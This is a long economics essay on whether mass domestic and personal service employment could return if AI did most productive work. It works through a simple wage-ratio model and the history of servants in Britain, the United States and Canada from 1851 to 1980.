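# Could mass personal service employment return if AI does most productive work?

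## The question, and the economics needed to answer it

Domestic service is paid work in or for a private household, such as cooking, cleaning, laundry or childcare. Around 1900 it was one of the largest occupations in the rich countries. In *The Number of Servants, 1900-1940*, Stigler (1946) counted 192 servants per 1,000 families in Britain in 1901 and 94 in the United States in 1900. By the 1950s live-in servants had almost disappeared from ordinary homes in both countries.

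The argument that service could return on that scale assumes that AI does most productive work and that the people who own the machines receive most of the income. The owners would then have money to spend, while nearly everyone else would have only time to sell. Factories without workers could supply the owners with food, houses and medicines, but not with a human being to cook, drive, teach, nurse or stand at the door. Those services may be what other people have left to offer.

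Even if machines do most productive work, their ownership need not be concentrated. Pension funds, governments or millions of small shareholders could own most of them, and somebody with a comfortable income from any of these has little reason to become another person's maid. Machine goods, meaning goods and services made without human labor, also do not strictly exist yet. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, said in a 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even where a machine does the final step, people add much of the value earlier in the supply chain. Counting all the inputs, owners of capital receive only about half the value of American computers and electronics. Trammell does expect some goods to stop needing any human labor. The possible return of servants suits a method that Alex Imas, who directs work on the economics of advanced AI at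 Google DeepMind, argued for in the same conversation, which is to assume an outcome and ask what would have to be true for it to happen. He favors this method because economists' forecasts disagree widely and nobody has good data on what consumers will want.

### What would count as a return

Two measures of domestic service are useful: the number of servants per 1,000 families, which Stigler used to compare countries, and domestic workers' share of all employment, which suits modern labor statistics better.

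The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labor agency, estimates that 80 million people worldwide were domestic workers in 2025, up from 75.6 million in 2019 (allAfrica, 2026). But their share of total employment stayed at around 2.2%. Raw counts can be even more misleading than this. Between 1900 and 1940, the number of American servants rose by more than a third while the number per family fell by 36%.

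Domestic work's share of employment varies widely around the world average. It made up about 1% of employees in Europe and Central Asia, according to the ILO (2021), but a third of all women's employment in the Arab States. WIEGO, a research network on informal work, reports in *domestic workers worldwide 5 key facts* that the share was below 2.5% in 97 of 155 countries.

A reasonable threshold for a mass return is the American level of 1900, about 94 servants per 1,000 families, or one for every eleven. In a hypothetical country with 1,200 workers per 1,000 households, that would be about 8% of the workforce, between three and four times today's world average. On the same assumption, a European country with 1% of its workforce in domestic service would have about a dozen servants per 1,000 households and would need nearly eight times as many. These figures allow only rough comparisons. Stigler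 thought the American totals were probably 10 or 20% too low, and more than four in five of today's domestic workers are informally employed, which makes them hard to count.

Both yardsticks also leave out much of personal service, the wider category of paid work done directly for another person. It includes waiters, private tutors, hotel staff and hairdressers, few of whom work in the customer's home. An economy of rich owners might therefore bring back personal service with many people working in restaurants and clinics but few as household servants. Those jobs would probably feel quite different from being a servant.

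### How many servants a town employs

The number of servants in a society equals total spending on service divided by what one servant costs. This is an identity, true by definition, but it becomes informative when one splits the spending into its parts:

servants = (number of employing households) × (share of income they spend on service) × (household income ÷ yearly cost of a servant)

The last term is the wage ratio. It shows how many servants a household could hire if it spent its whole income on them.

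A hypothetical town has 1,000 households, of which 100 are rich and spend a tenth of their income on service. Each rich household has an income of $400,000 a year and a servant costs $20,000, so the wage ratio is 20. The town employs 100 × 0.1 × 20 = 200 servants, or two for each rich household. That is one for every five households overall, slightly more than in Britain in 1901. If the cost of a servant rises to $100,000 while the incomes of the rich stay the same, the ratio falls to 4 and the town employs 40 servants. Each rich household can then afford two-fifths of a servant, or someone who comes in two days a week. Four-fifths of the jobs disappear, even though nobody in the town has become poorer or less keen on having servants.

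If everybody's income doubles, including servants', the ratio of employers' incomes to servants' wages stays the same, and so does the number of servants. Stigler noticed this in the data. Richer countries did not have noticeably more or fewer servants, and England had far more per family than the United States. He suggested that the spread of incomes might matter more than their level, since a society with many rich and many poor families has plenty of employers and plenty of recruits. He could not test the idea because he lacked figures on income distribution.

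The share of income spent on service can also change. If service is a luxury, meaning that households spend a growing share of their budget on it as they get richer, rich owners will spend more than a tenth on it. Satiation, the point at which more of a good adds almost nothing to a person's well-being, pushes the other way. Suppose one household in the town held all the income of the 100 rich households. To keep 200 people in work, it would have to hire all of them itself, and the last hundred would probably have little to do. So a few very rich households may employ fewer servants than a broad upper class with the same total income.

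For mass service to return, then, enough households must have a high wage ratio. Two more conditions have to hold as well.

Workers must have no better alternative to the job on offer, whether another job, family support or a public income. The best alternative is called the outside option, and it sets the reservation wage, the lowest pay at which a person will take the work. Pay is only part of the comparison. In 1908 Maine's labor bureau found perhaps 10,000 unfilled posts for servants, although servants there earned more than young women in shops and factories. The median servant earned $4 a week plus room and board. The bureau blamed snobbery that treated servants as a lower caste. Stigler suspected that the wage offered for the unfilled posts was low. Both explanations can be true, because people who dislike an occupation will ask for more money to enter it.

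There must also be no machine that buyers prefer at the price. Even if a robot folds laundry better than any cleaner, buyers will still hire the cleaner if the robot costs more. Some people want a human cook, while others would pay extra to have nobody in the house who can overhear them. In the town, if good household machines led the rich to spend 2% of their income on service instead of 10%, employment would fall from 200 to 40 even if the wage ratio stayed at 20. The fivefold rise in the cost of a servant produced the same loss.

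### Service as display

There would still be some reasons to hire a person even if a machine could do the work perfectly. Thorstein Veblen, an American economist, gave the classic account of one of them in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). Veblen used "leisure" to mean time visibly spent on nothing productive, which advertises wealth because most people cannot afford it. A rich man can display more leisure than his own time allows by keeping a footman in livery to stand in the hall, where visitors will see him. Veblen called this vicarious leisure because the servant is idle on the master's behalf. In a passage that Stigler quotes, Veblen called the need for it "a dominant incentive to the keeping of servants".

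Veblen went further and overstated the role of reputation in his own time. He held that with the household appliances of 1899, scarcely anyone would employ servants except for the sake of reputation. Stigler remarked that only a childless man could have written that. In Stigler's figures for 1900, about one in five of the 1.5 million American servants was a launderer or laundress, and washing laundry does little to display an employer's status.

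Status service, which people buy partly because having others serve them shows rank, may fit a heavily automated economy better than service bought only for the chores. Once machines do the washing, people who still hire servants will want something besides clean sheets. Status service has some protection from automation because a cheap machine that anyone can own shows no rank, but rich households can still show rank by buying yachts, paintings and land instead.

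Human-intrinsic service is service whose buyer values the fact that a human provides it. The buyer need not be trying to impress anyone. A dying patient who wants a person at the bedside, and would not accept a machine with the same skills, is buying human-intrinsic service. Imas calls the sector that sells such goods and services the relational sector, and believes it could stay valuable because humans will remain scarce even when machines are plentiful. The usual examples are ballerinas and baristas, but Imas would also include a doctor who only delivers the diagnosis and offers support while a machine does the rest of the job, provided that patients would pay more to keep the doctor there.

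### Jobs, pay and the gap

Arguments about a servant economy often fail to separate how many jobs there would be, how well they would pay in absolute terms, and how that pay would compare with the owners' incomes. The town example shows how differently these three can turn out. In every row below, 100 rich households spend a tenth of their income on service, and the only cost of employing a servant is the servant's pay.

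| Situation | Income of a rich household | Servant's pay | Wage ratio | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $400,000 | $20,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Good alternatives: nobody will serve for less than $100,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | 4 | 40 |
| No alternatives: one person from each of the other 900 households must find work as a servant | $400,000 | $4,444 | 90 | 900 |
| Machine boom: owners' incomes rise tenfold and servants' pay triples | $4,000,000 | $60,000 | 67 | 667 |

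The town with no alternatives has full employment and misery. If spending on service is fixed, more applicants can find work only by accepting lower pay, and this continues until pay reaches the reservation wage. The machine boom is harder to judge because servants become better off but fall much further behind their employers. Their wages triple, and their pay buys even more if machines have made goods cheaper. As a share of an owner's income, however, their pay falls from a twentieth to about a sixty-seventh.

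The ILO's figures on current pay compare domestic workers with other employees, not with the people who employ them. Domestic workers earned on average 53.3% of other employees' monthly wages, and allAfrica reports that the gap has widened since 2019.

### The United States in late 2026

The usual measure of how income divides between workers and owners of capital is the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers. In the third quarter of 2026, the pay and benefits of American employees came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, which put 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). A separate government series, covering nonfarm businesses, fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income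 falls to a new low*, 2026). It fell again to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

The fall in labor's share of income does not show that machines are already replacing people. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that the productivity gains so far predate AI. Imas doubts that the long decline is real, citing research in which it disappears once the accounting rules are held constant. A falling labor share also does not by itself create employers of servants, because some of the profits go to pension funds and small savers.

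Current employment looks nothing like a world in which AI does most productive work. In November, 80.7% of prime-age Americans (25 to 54) had a job, and unemployment was 4.03% (Berger 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*). Imas told Patel that prime-age employment in 2026 was second only to its peak in 2000. He thought this would have surprised David Ricardo, the economist who two centuries ago came to fear that machines would leave workers idle. Machines did take over most of the jobs of Ricardo's day, but people found other work.

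Some signs are weaker. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that hourly wages rose 3% over the year to November while prices rose 3.7%, and that the labor force shrank by a million. Berger attributes the shrinkage to a break in the population estimates and finds that the labor force grew by 337,000 on a series that corrects for it. The loss of purchasing power hurts workers, but the economy is still far from one in which most people have only personal service to sell. Such an economy remains possible, but for now most Americans who don't want to be servants can find other work.

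## Britain, 1851 to 1951: how mass domestic service grew and ended

In 1901 domestic service employed more people in England and Wales than farming, coal mining or textiles. Outram (2017), in *The Demand for Residential Domestic Service in the London of 1901*, puts the number at just under 1.7 million women and girls and 124,000 men and boys. The typical employer was an urban middle-class family with one to three servants. Few servants worked in great country houses. By the 1950s the typical domestic worker was a cleaner who came for a few hours and went home.

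### The census figures and why they disagree

The table below starts from Stigler's series. He labeled it Great Britain, but dividing his totals by his ratios gives a 1901 population of 32.5 million, which was that of England and Wales alone. The 1851 row is a rough calculation from figures in Xuesheng You's *Female relatives and domestic service in nineteenth-century England and Wales* (2023) and covers only women aged 15 or over. The shares of employed women in 1891 and 1931 come from History & Policy's *Conditions in British domestic service*. The 1901 share divides Stigler's total by the 4.2 million women the census classed as occupied.

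| Year | Servants | Per 1,000 families | Share of employed women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1851 | about 750,000 | about 200 | 35% |
| 1891 | – | – | 41% (inflated) |
| 1901 | 1,344,000 | 192 | about 32% |
| 1911 | 1,361,000 | 171 | – |
| 1921 | 1,232,000 | 141 | – |
| 1931 | 1,484,000 | 145 | 24% |
| 1944 | – | about 48 | – |

Britain held no census in 1941, so the last row applies a wartime estimate to the 1931 ratio. The estimate, which Stigler cites, is that the number of servants in the United Kingdom fell by two-thirds between 1939 and 1944.

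Between 1851 and 1901 the number of servants rose by about four-fifths and the number of families by nearly nine-tenths, so Victorian domestic service grew mostly because the population did. The number of servants per 1,000 families then fell by 47 in the thirty years to 1931, and by roughly twice as much in five years of war.

Other sources give different numbers, partly because the census categories kept changing. Outram's total for 1901 is far above Stigler's because it covers "domestic and other servants", which presumably includes laundresses, charwomen (women hired by the day to clean) and similar workers. The historian Edward Higgs (1983) explains in *Domestic Servants and Households in Victorian England* that the 1891 figure reached 41% because officials that year counted as servants all the female relatives who reported "helping at home" or doing "housework". An earlier historian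 had accepted the figure and dated the peak of domestic service to 1891, but others later re-sorted the categories and dated it to 1871.

Higgs thought that even the corrected figures included many women who were nobody's employee. Census clerks in 1871 worked under written instructions to class a daughter or sister described as "housekeeper" or "servant" under that occupation. Higgs also sampled one in four of the households with servants in Rochdale, a Lancashire mill town, in 1851. Of the 66 housekeepers aged 20 or over in the sample, 54 were household heads or the heads' wives or other relatives. Four times 66 is 264, close to the 262 in the published tables, so the clerks had apparently counted all of them as servants, including the housewives.

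Rochdale was unusual. Xuesheng You used the complete 1851 records, about 18 million entries, and found that 13% of the women recorded as general servants were related to the head of the household, about half the share in the Rochdale sample. The clerks also seem to have left about two-fifths of these relatives out of the published tables. The problem therefore affects less than a tenth of the published total, not the 46% Higgs had suggested.

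You also argues that many of these relatives really were servants. Some slept at home and went out to work in other people's houses, which would explain why so many lived with farm laborers and laundry workers, who could hardly have afforded to keep a daughter at home to do housework. Male relatives appear as servants at about the same rate as female ones, which would be odd if "servant" only meant someone who did the family's housework. You estimates that including the working relatives the census missed would raise the number of female general servants from about 525,000 to between 720,000 and 770,000, and that adding some of the wives would bring it to around a million. These estimates are useful for the history of women's work, but they are a poor guide to how many people can make a living from service, because most of the extra women probably earned no wage.

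The sources appear to conflict most over 1931. Stigler gives 145 servants per 1,000 families, but A Vision of Britain's *Percentages of Private Families with Resident Domestic Servants to Total Private Families*, which reproduces a census table, shows that only 4.8% of families had a servant living in. The figures can both be right if Stigler's includes servants who lived out. Of every 1,000 families, 37 had one resident servant and 11 had more than one. If those 11 averaged three each, there were 70 resident servants per 1,000 families. To reach 145 with resident servants alone, the 11 would have needed to average nearly ten each.

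Most of the other 75 must have lived elsewhere. History & Policy puts the share of servants who lived out between the wars at around a third, which would be 48 of the 145. If Stigler's total includes servants in hotels, hospitals and schools, they make up some of the remaining 27. On Merseyside, the area around Liverpool, only about 5% of female indoor servants worked outside private households in 1921. If the country was similar, either more than a third of servants lived out or the larger households kept more than three each. The exact split is uncertain, but a country could clearly have one servant for every seven families while fewer than one family in twenty had a live-in servant.

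### Pay, with board and lodging

Servants' cash wages looked low partly because employers also fed and housed them. Clara Collet's 1899 report for the Board of Trade put servants' wages in London at about £7 a year for girls under 15 and £12 for those aged 15 to 19. Shop assistants are a fair comparison because many of them lived in too. Outram reports evidence that Collet gathered about them for a royal commission in 1892. One witness gave salaries of £16 to £27 a year plus food and accommodation, and others said pay started at £12 and rose to £30 or £40. A girl could therefore start on about the same terms in either job.

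Office work paid much more in cash. In 1901, women clerks in the civil service started at £55 a year, without board. A young servant earning £12 plus her keep would have matched that only if her keep was worth £43, more than three times her wage. The clerks were probably older and better educated, however. In the Lancashire textile districts, factories offered women better pay and more independence than service did.

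Servants' pay seems to have risen relative to other women's pay in the late Victorian period. The main source is W. T. Layton's 1908 study of servants' wages over fifty years, which Higgs cites as evidence of the rise while warning that the indices are imperfect. The rise suggests that recruits were becoming harder to find, since pay should have lagged if employers had been losing interest in servants.

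Much better figures exist for Merseyside around 1931. *Domestic Service* (Parker and McCrindell, 1932) combined a house-to-house survey of more than 500 non-resident cleaners and servants with records from the Liverpool Employment Exchange, the state job center, and answers from 88 housewives. Resident maids aged 21 or over in the housewives' homes earned a median of 17 shillings and 3 pence a week and worked about 62 hours. Regular daily servants aged 22 to 39 earned 12 shillings, and daily servants of all ages averaged about 42 hours. With twelve pence to the shilling, both groups made a little over 3 pence an hour in cash. Resident maids also got a bed and all their meals, while daily servants got only the meals that fell within their working hours and often paid their own tram fares.

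So a woman who chose daily work gave up her lodging, some food and about five shillings a week for 20 hours of her own time. She may have given up less than this, because the housewives were better-off than most employers and probably paid more. Even so, daily service was growing. Parker and McCrindell thought young women cared less about the shorter hours than about living with their families and spending their evenings like a sister who worked in a shop or factory. Shop assistants on Merseyside worked about 50 hours a week, twelve fewer than resident maids.

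### Which households could afford servants

Outram made the first statistical estimate of how demand for resident servants depended on income. The census recorded servants but not incomes, so Outram took the salaries of civil servants appointed without a competitive examination from a parliamentary paper and looked up the same people in the 1901 census. He dropped 15 households with far more servants than their salaries could explain, which left 492 London households with salaries from £100 to £2,000 and a median of £300. On average they had 0.92 resident servants. Not counting nurses and governesses, 228 households had no resident servants, 180 had one, 55 had two and 29 had three or more.

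His model assumes that each household has an underlying demand for servants, which depends on its income, the age of its head and who else lives there. The household hires one servant when demand passes a first threshold, another when it passes a second, and so on. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced, which is sensible because a household with two servants can employ a cook and a housemaid rather than two general servants.

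For a married man of 40 in Wandsworth with a teenage daughter and a younger son, the model predicts a 63% chance of having one servant on £100 a year and a 13% chance of having none. The most likely number was still one at £300, but rose to two or more at £400 and three at £1,000. Across several types of household, the predicted number ranged from 1.3 to 2.1 at the average income of about £380 and from 3.2 to 4.5 at £1,050. Income was 2.8 times as high, but the number of servants was only 2.2 to 2.5 times as high, so by headcount service was not quite a luxury in the economist's sense of something for which demand rises faster than income. Richer households hired more expensive servants, however, so their spending on service may have risen faster.

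Family composition mattered almost as much as income. Marriage raised the demand for servants. Small children had no detectable effect, perhaps because they created more housework but also left less money for servants. Older daughters lowered demand, probably because they did housework themselves. School-age boys, whose families had school fees to pay, also lowered it.

Outram also turned the model around to estimate a household's income from the number of servants it kept. The results for the same Wandsworth family are as follows:

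| Resident servants | Estimated income | Likeliest income range | Probability of that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £211 | £100–150 | 40% |
| 1 | £264 | £251–350 | 29% |
| 2 | £351 | £251–350 | 29% |
| 3 | £575 | £351–450 | 23% |
| 4 | £984 | £1,001–2,000 | 41% |

The probabilities are low, so a historian can infer little about a family's income just from the fact that it kept one maid. The table is still better than the Victorian household manuals that historians had relied on. Mrs Beeton's manual recommended four servants on £1,000 a year. For incomes between £300 and £1,000, the manuals generally assumed about one more servant than these families had.

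Outram had good statistical reasons to exclude the 15 households, but without them his estimates describe salaried employers. One of the 15 belonged to Major William Hussey, an official of the royal parks who earned about £330. Wages alone for his nine servants, who included a butler and a footman, came to well over £200. Hussey had inherited money and was descended from Robert Clive, who made a fortune in India. Outram concludes that the most lavish households generally lived on property income. An economy of wealthy owners would have more households like Hussey's.

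### What ended mass service

The most common explanation for the decline of domestic service is that women found better jobs, and some evidence for this dates from long before the decline. According to Xuesheng You, 9.1% of households in England and Wales had a live-in general servant who was not a relative in 1851, but only 4.0% did in the Lancashire textile districts. Mill owners and shopkeepers there had money, but the mills competed for the same young women.

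The ages of servants on Merseyside also fit this explanation. Between 1901 and 1921 the number of female servants under 25 fell by about half, from 20,391 to 10,370, while the number aged 45 or over rose by nearly half. Parker and McCrindell thought chain stores had competed with service for workers there more than factories had. Girls under 21 could get shop work fairly easily, which seems to have raised the wages mistresses had to pay them. Older women had fewer choices. Service recovered when jobs became scarce everywhere in the slump, and England and Wales had 250,000 more servants in 1931 than in 1921.

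Higgs objected that this account does not explain why women preferred the other jobs, and that some of those jobs were the old housework in another place. A woman who once washed clothes in a private scullery might now do it in a commercial laundry. Higgs is right about the work, but the laundry job still differed from domestic service because the shift ended. Merseyside fits the account less well. It had few other jobs for women, so servants there were low-paid and relatively plentiful for a northern town. Yet servants in private households fell from 17.5 per 100 families in 1901 to 9.1 in 1921, a much steeper fall than the national one. Parker and McCrindell blamed the war and the departure of car-owning families to the countryside, so part of the local fall was probably due to employers moving away.

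The First World War had a smaller effect than people often assume. The ratio of servants to families fell by 18% between 1911 and 1921, after falling 11% in the previous decade, and by 1931 there were more servants than in any other year Stigler covers. The Second World War had a larger effect. A fall of two-thirds would have brought the ratio to about 48 per 1,000 families, and Stigler noted that Britain then had about as many servants per head as the United States, after decades of having far more.

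Stigler suspected that a war permanently reduces domestic service only if women can find other work afterward. Britain's experience after the two world wars supports him. After the first, unemployment was high and many women went back to service. After the second, full employment kept young women out of it. Similarly, Britain admitted many Jewish refugees in the 1930s on permits for domestic work, and History & Policy reports that few stayed in it long once the war opened other jobs.

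Higher taxes and narrower income gaps could have ended service by lowering the wage ratio, and with it employers' demand for servants. The standard rate of income tax rose from about 6% before the First World War to more than 20% in 1931 and 50% during the Second. But there were 120,000 more servants in 1931 than in 1911. Rising wages probably lowered the ratio more than taxes did in that period. Parker and McCrindell believed that servants' money wages had roughly doubled since before the First World War. For a household whose income had not changed, this would halve the ratio, as a 50% tax would. Most employers' money incomes had also risen, so the ratio fell by less than that.

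High taxes may have helped to prevent domestic service from recovering after 1945, but they coincided with full employment, so the timing cannot separate their effects. Later events give the tax explanation some support. History & Policy describes a rise in domestic employment in the 1980s, when inequality was growing and well-paid people in the southeast of England kept up demand. Unemployment was also high then, so workers had fewer alternatives.

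Smaller families explain more of the early decline in servants than is usually recognised. Between 1901 and 1931 the number of servants per 1,000 families fell by 25%, but the number per 1,000 people fell by only 10%. The average family shrank from about 4.7 people to 3.9, so the same population formed more households. More than half of the fall per family therefore came from dividing by a larger number of families. This does not mean that people with fewer children wanted less help. In Outram's sample young children made no difference to the number of servants, and Higgs notes that the middle classes were probably already limiting births in the 1850s, when servant numbers were rising. Smaller families also cannot explain a collapse that took five years.

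The same objection applies to smaller houses and to appliances, which came too late. History & Policy describes interwar homes that still had basement kitchens, coal fires and many stairs, where servants worked with scrubbing brushes and laundry dollies (wooden tools for stirring the wash). Appliances spread slowly. They probably mattered most after the war, when they helped families manage without the maids they could no longer find.

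This evidence suggests that better jobs contributed most to the decline of domestic service, and the Second World War made them available to almost everyone at once. Many employers still wanted help. In 1964, when newspapers were describing the age of the servantless home, the British Federation of University Women surveyed its members, and more than 90% of those who replied employed domestic help, from resident servants to au pairs. They were an unusually privileged group.

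### Governments try to fill the posts

Between the wars, posts for servants went unfilled while women were unemployed, and governments tried to match them. A 1923 inquiry sponsored by the Ministry of Labour preferred voluntary action to regulation, and decided against making employers give references because it thought this would be too bureaucratic. The government then focused on training. History & Policy reports that the courses rarely appealed to young women, and that those who took them tended to choose hospitals and other institutions over private homes.

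Liverpool had somewhat better results. Its day training center took women of 18 or over who had never been in service and taught them for three months, after which they found places easily. A special course for daily servants in 1931 did worse. The ministry trained forty carefully selected women over 25, who came out expecting higher pay. They usually asked for 15 shillings a week plus food, above the local average, and the Employment Exchange had trouble placing them because housewives would not pay more for trained servants. Officials did not repeat the course.

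The Liverpool exchange also opened a department for resident posts in July 1928. In its first year 1,546 women registered for 1,026 vacancies, or 1.5 women per vacancy. In the second half of 1931 there were 819 women for 380 vacancies, or 2.2 per vacancy. Parker and McCrindell attributed the surplus partly to a recent change in how officials administered unemployment benefit for women. A woman who lost her benefit had a worse alternative to service, but this could not increase the number of employers, and vacancies were falling because the slump had hit employers too. The exchange filled 310 posts in those six months, a slower rate than in its first year.

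Servants had little protection against unemployment. National Insurance had covered some workers against it since 1911, but History & Policy dates servants' inclusion to 1938, making them one of the last groups to join. They had paid into health insurance well before then. Parker and McCrindell used this difference as evidence that service was recovering in the 1920s, because the number of women paying for health insurance had grown much faster than the number paying for unemployment insurance. The lack of unemployment cover probably made recruitment harder, since a shop assistant who became a maid risked having no benefit if the family let her go, and she might lose her home on the same day.

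### From the live-in maid to the part-time cleaner

The historian Selina Todd argues in *Domestic Service and Class Relations in Britain, 1900-1950* that service changed rather than declined, as the live-in housemaid of the 1900s gave way to the part-time cleaner of the 1950s. When she wrote, one in ten British households employed a domestic worker. That was about twice the share of families with a resident servant in 1931, and slightly above the 9.1% with a live-in general servant in 1851.

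The change was also gradual, and had begun by about 1901. Outram estimates that London then had perhaps 200,000 women and girls working as resident servants, and another 100,000 who came in by the day, took in laundry or did cleaning. Edwardian mistresses generally considered daily servants inferior and wanted someone within call at all hours, but many families already hired help by the day or for particular tasks.

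Todd is right that employing someone to do the housework never went out of fashion, but a household with a cleaner buys far less labor than one with a maid, so domestic service in Britain now supports far fewer people. If the one in ten households that employ a cleaner each do so for four hours a week, that makes 400 hours of work per 1,000 households, or ten full-time jobs. In 1931 there were about 70 resident servants per 1,000 families. Working the 62 hours a week that Parker and McCrindell found, they supplied more than 4,000 hours, not counting the work of dailies.

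## The United States, 1900 to 1980: domestic service, race and law

American domestic service started the century at half the British level and declined more slowly. Between 1939 and 1944, when Britain lost two-thirds of its servants, the United States lost about a fifth. The decline took eighty years, as one group of women after another found other work. US-born white women left early, immigrants' daughters avoided the job their mothers had done, and Black women left last.

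### Counting American servants

The census had no category for domestic servants before 1940, so Stigler built one, as he explains in *Appendices to "Domestic Servants in the United States, 1900-1940"* (1946). He took four occupations made up mostly of servants (cooks, untrained nurses, launderers who worked outside laundries, and "other servants") and subtracted the people who worked in hotels, boarding houses and restaurants. For the years before 1930, the categories were cruder, and he mostly applied proportions from later years. He left out housekeepers because enumerators kept recording housewives under that title, as Victorian enumerators had in Rochdale. Alba Edwards, a census statistician who included housekeepers and most doubtful cases, counted 2.5 million servants in 1930, compared with Stigler's 2 million.

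The 1950 row comes from a later study, Stigler's *Routine Personal Services* (1956).

| Year | Servants | Per 1,000 families | Black share of female servants | Foreign-born white share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1,509,000 | 94 | 34% | 23% |
| 1910 | 1,867,000 | 93 | 41% | 21% |
| 1920 | 1,484,000 | 61 | 46% | 17% |
| 1930 | 2,025,000 | 68 | 47% | 15% |
| 1940 | 2,098,000 | 60 | 45% | – |
| 1950 | 1,513,000 | 34 | – | – |

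The census recorded 380,000 fewer servants in 1920 than in 1910, but some of the missing servants were probably still working. In 1910 the Census Bureau had emphatically told its enumerators to find out everyone's occupation, and in 1920 it dropped that instruction.

Later censuses counted private household workers, a slightly different category from Stigler's. There were about 1.8 million in 1960, 1.2 million in 1970 and 0.6 million in 1980, or roughly 34, 19 and 7 per 1,000 households. Stigler's guess in 1946 that perhaps a million servants would remain a generation later was close.

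### Rich families, rich countries and inequality

Income largely determined which families had servants. In 1935–36, the 2.6% of families with more than $5,000 a year accounted for 46% of all spending on domestic service, according to Stigler's *Factors Affecting the Income of Servants* (1946). Among middle-income families, a 1% higher income was associated with about 2% more spending on service. Among richer families the figure was 1.4%, so the share of income spent on service still rose with income, but more slowly.

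If the same relation had held over time and across countries, the number of servants would have soared as Americans got richer, and rich countries would have had more servants than poor ones, but neither was true. Rising pay for servants does not explain the decline in servants per American family, at least before 1940. The average family's income was 5.6 times a servant's yearly cash wage in 1899 and still about 5.3 times in 1939, while the number of servants per family fell by more than a third.

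By 1956 Stigler could test his conjecture that inequality affects the number of servants more than wealth does. He compared the American states in 1940, using tax returns to estimate the share of each state's income going to the top 1% of recipients. He fitted an equation that predicted servants per family from this share, servants' pay and average family income. Each extra percentage point of income going to the top 1% came with about five more servants per 1,000 families. Average income made no detectable difference, although it had seemed to matter a great deal in his earlier analysis, which had no measure of inequality.

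This supports the conjecture but doesn't settle it. Servants' pay and family income moved together so closely across states that Stigler admitted he could not be certain income was unimportant. In Delaware the top 1% received 32% of all income, twice the share in Florida, the next highest state, and an outlier that large can skew the estimate. The equation also left out race. Southern states tended to have more unequal incomes than the Midwest, and they also had many Black women whom other employers would not hire. Economists have since tested the conjecture with better data.

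### Who did the work

Black and immigrant women made up more than half of female servants in every census from 1900 to 1930. Stigler's *The Characteristics of Servants* (1946) attributes this to the low status of the work, the lack of educational requirements and discrimination in other jobs.

Immigrant families tended to leave domestic service after about a generation. In 1900, 38% of foreign-born white women in the labor force were servants or waitresses, compared with 22% of the American-born daughters of immigrants and 18% of women whose parents were also born in the country. By 1920 the share in both American-born groups was about 7%. New immigrants had kept up the supply of servants, but immigration fell from nearly a million people a year in 1906–10 to 44,000 a year in the early 1930s.

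Black women could not leave service in the same way. The share of working Black women employed as servants rose from 42% in 1900 to 54% in 1940, while the share of all working women in service fell from 31% to 17%. Black women's daughters were born in the country and spoke English, but employers still refused to hire them for other jobs.

The effect on the market is clearest in the South. In 1940 the region had one servant for every ten families, compared with one for every fourteen in the Northeast, although the South was poorer. Southern servants who worked full time earned an average of $248 a year in cash, less than half the northeastern figure of $527. Stigler found no systematic regional difference in pay once he compared cities of similar size and racial composition. Servants were probably cheap in the South because so many women there had no other work open to them, and families of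 modest means could therefore afford one.

### The price of refusing

In 1908, Maine had about as many unfilled posts for servants as it had servants, although the posts paid better than shops and factories. Long hours help to explain the shortage. Employers in the Maine survey reported a median working day of ten hours, but 67 of them answered only "as many as duties require". Stigler's *The Wages and Hours of Servants* (1946) discusses a national survey from about 1899 in which employers thought their servants were busy for nine hours a day, while the servants said twelve.

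Maine's figures show that women turned down better pay, but not how much better. An estimate has to come from Canada, whose 1901 census recorded what people earned. Sager (2007), in *The Transformation of the Canadian Domestic Servant, 1871–1931*, compared women aged 16 to 28 in seven Ontario towns. Live-in servants averaged $131 a year in wages, factory workers $206, shop workers $201 and office workers $252. Board and lodging cost a single worker about $130 a year, or perhaps $80 for someone who shared a small house and ate modestly. If a servant's board and lodging were worth the same, her total pay was between $211 and $261.

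A young woman who chose the factory therefore gave up between $5 and $55 a year, at most a little over a quarter of her factory wage. One who could get office work gave up almost nothing and may have gained. Factory and office workers could also expect raises, while servants in their late twenties earned less than servants in their late teens. A general servant who became a cook gained less than $20 a year.

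This modest premium for service soon disappeared. By 1921 Canadian servants' average cash earnings had grown 2.4-fold, barely ahead of prices, while those of all working women had grown 3.1-fold. If the value of board and lodging had kept pace with prices, a live-in servant's total pay was then worth between $465 and $580, compared with $468 for women in shoe factories and $575 for saleswomen. Sager concludes that women who rejected service did not sacrifice higher earnings. That is slightly too strong for a teenager choosing between service and factory work in 1901, but it seems right for anyone looking a few years ahead, and for nearly everyone by 1921.

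Living in may have put women off more than the housework did. Across Canada in 1901, female servants who lived out earned about the same cash as those who lived in, $130 against $129. Those who lived out therefore gave up the whole value of board and lodging, which could be half of a live-in servant's total pay. Many were older women with homes of their own, so free lodging was worth less to them. Even so, the gap in total pay is large, and it is consistent with the move to daily work on Merseyside.

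Canadian employers complained of shortages for decades without offering competitive wages. They campaigned for more immigrants instead, and rejected proposals to fix servants' hours. Sager writes that supply and demand seemed to have been suspended, but the employers' behaviour makes sense if demand for servants fell sharply as wages rose. Stigler compared American states and estimated that a 1% rise in servants' wages reduced the number employed by 2.3%, though he called the number tentative. If the estimate is roughly right, most families who wanted a maid at the old wage would sooner do without one than pay much more, and the vacancies in Maine overstate how many servants people were prepared to hire.

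### The laws that left servants out

In the 1930s Congress gave American workers old-age pensions, a right to organize and a minimum wage, but excluded domestic workers from all three. The Social Security Act of 1935 excluded domestic service in private homes, as did the National Labor Relations Act of the same year, which protects workers who form unions. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set minimum wages and overtime pay for workers engaged in interstate commerce, so it did not cover domestic workers in private homes.

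These exclusions affected Black women far more than white women. According to *The Economic Status of Black Women* (United States Commission on Civil Rights, 1990), close to 60% of employed Black women were domestic servants in 1940, and another 11% were farm laborers, whom Congress had also left out. Only 9% of white women worked in the two occupations combined.

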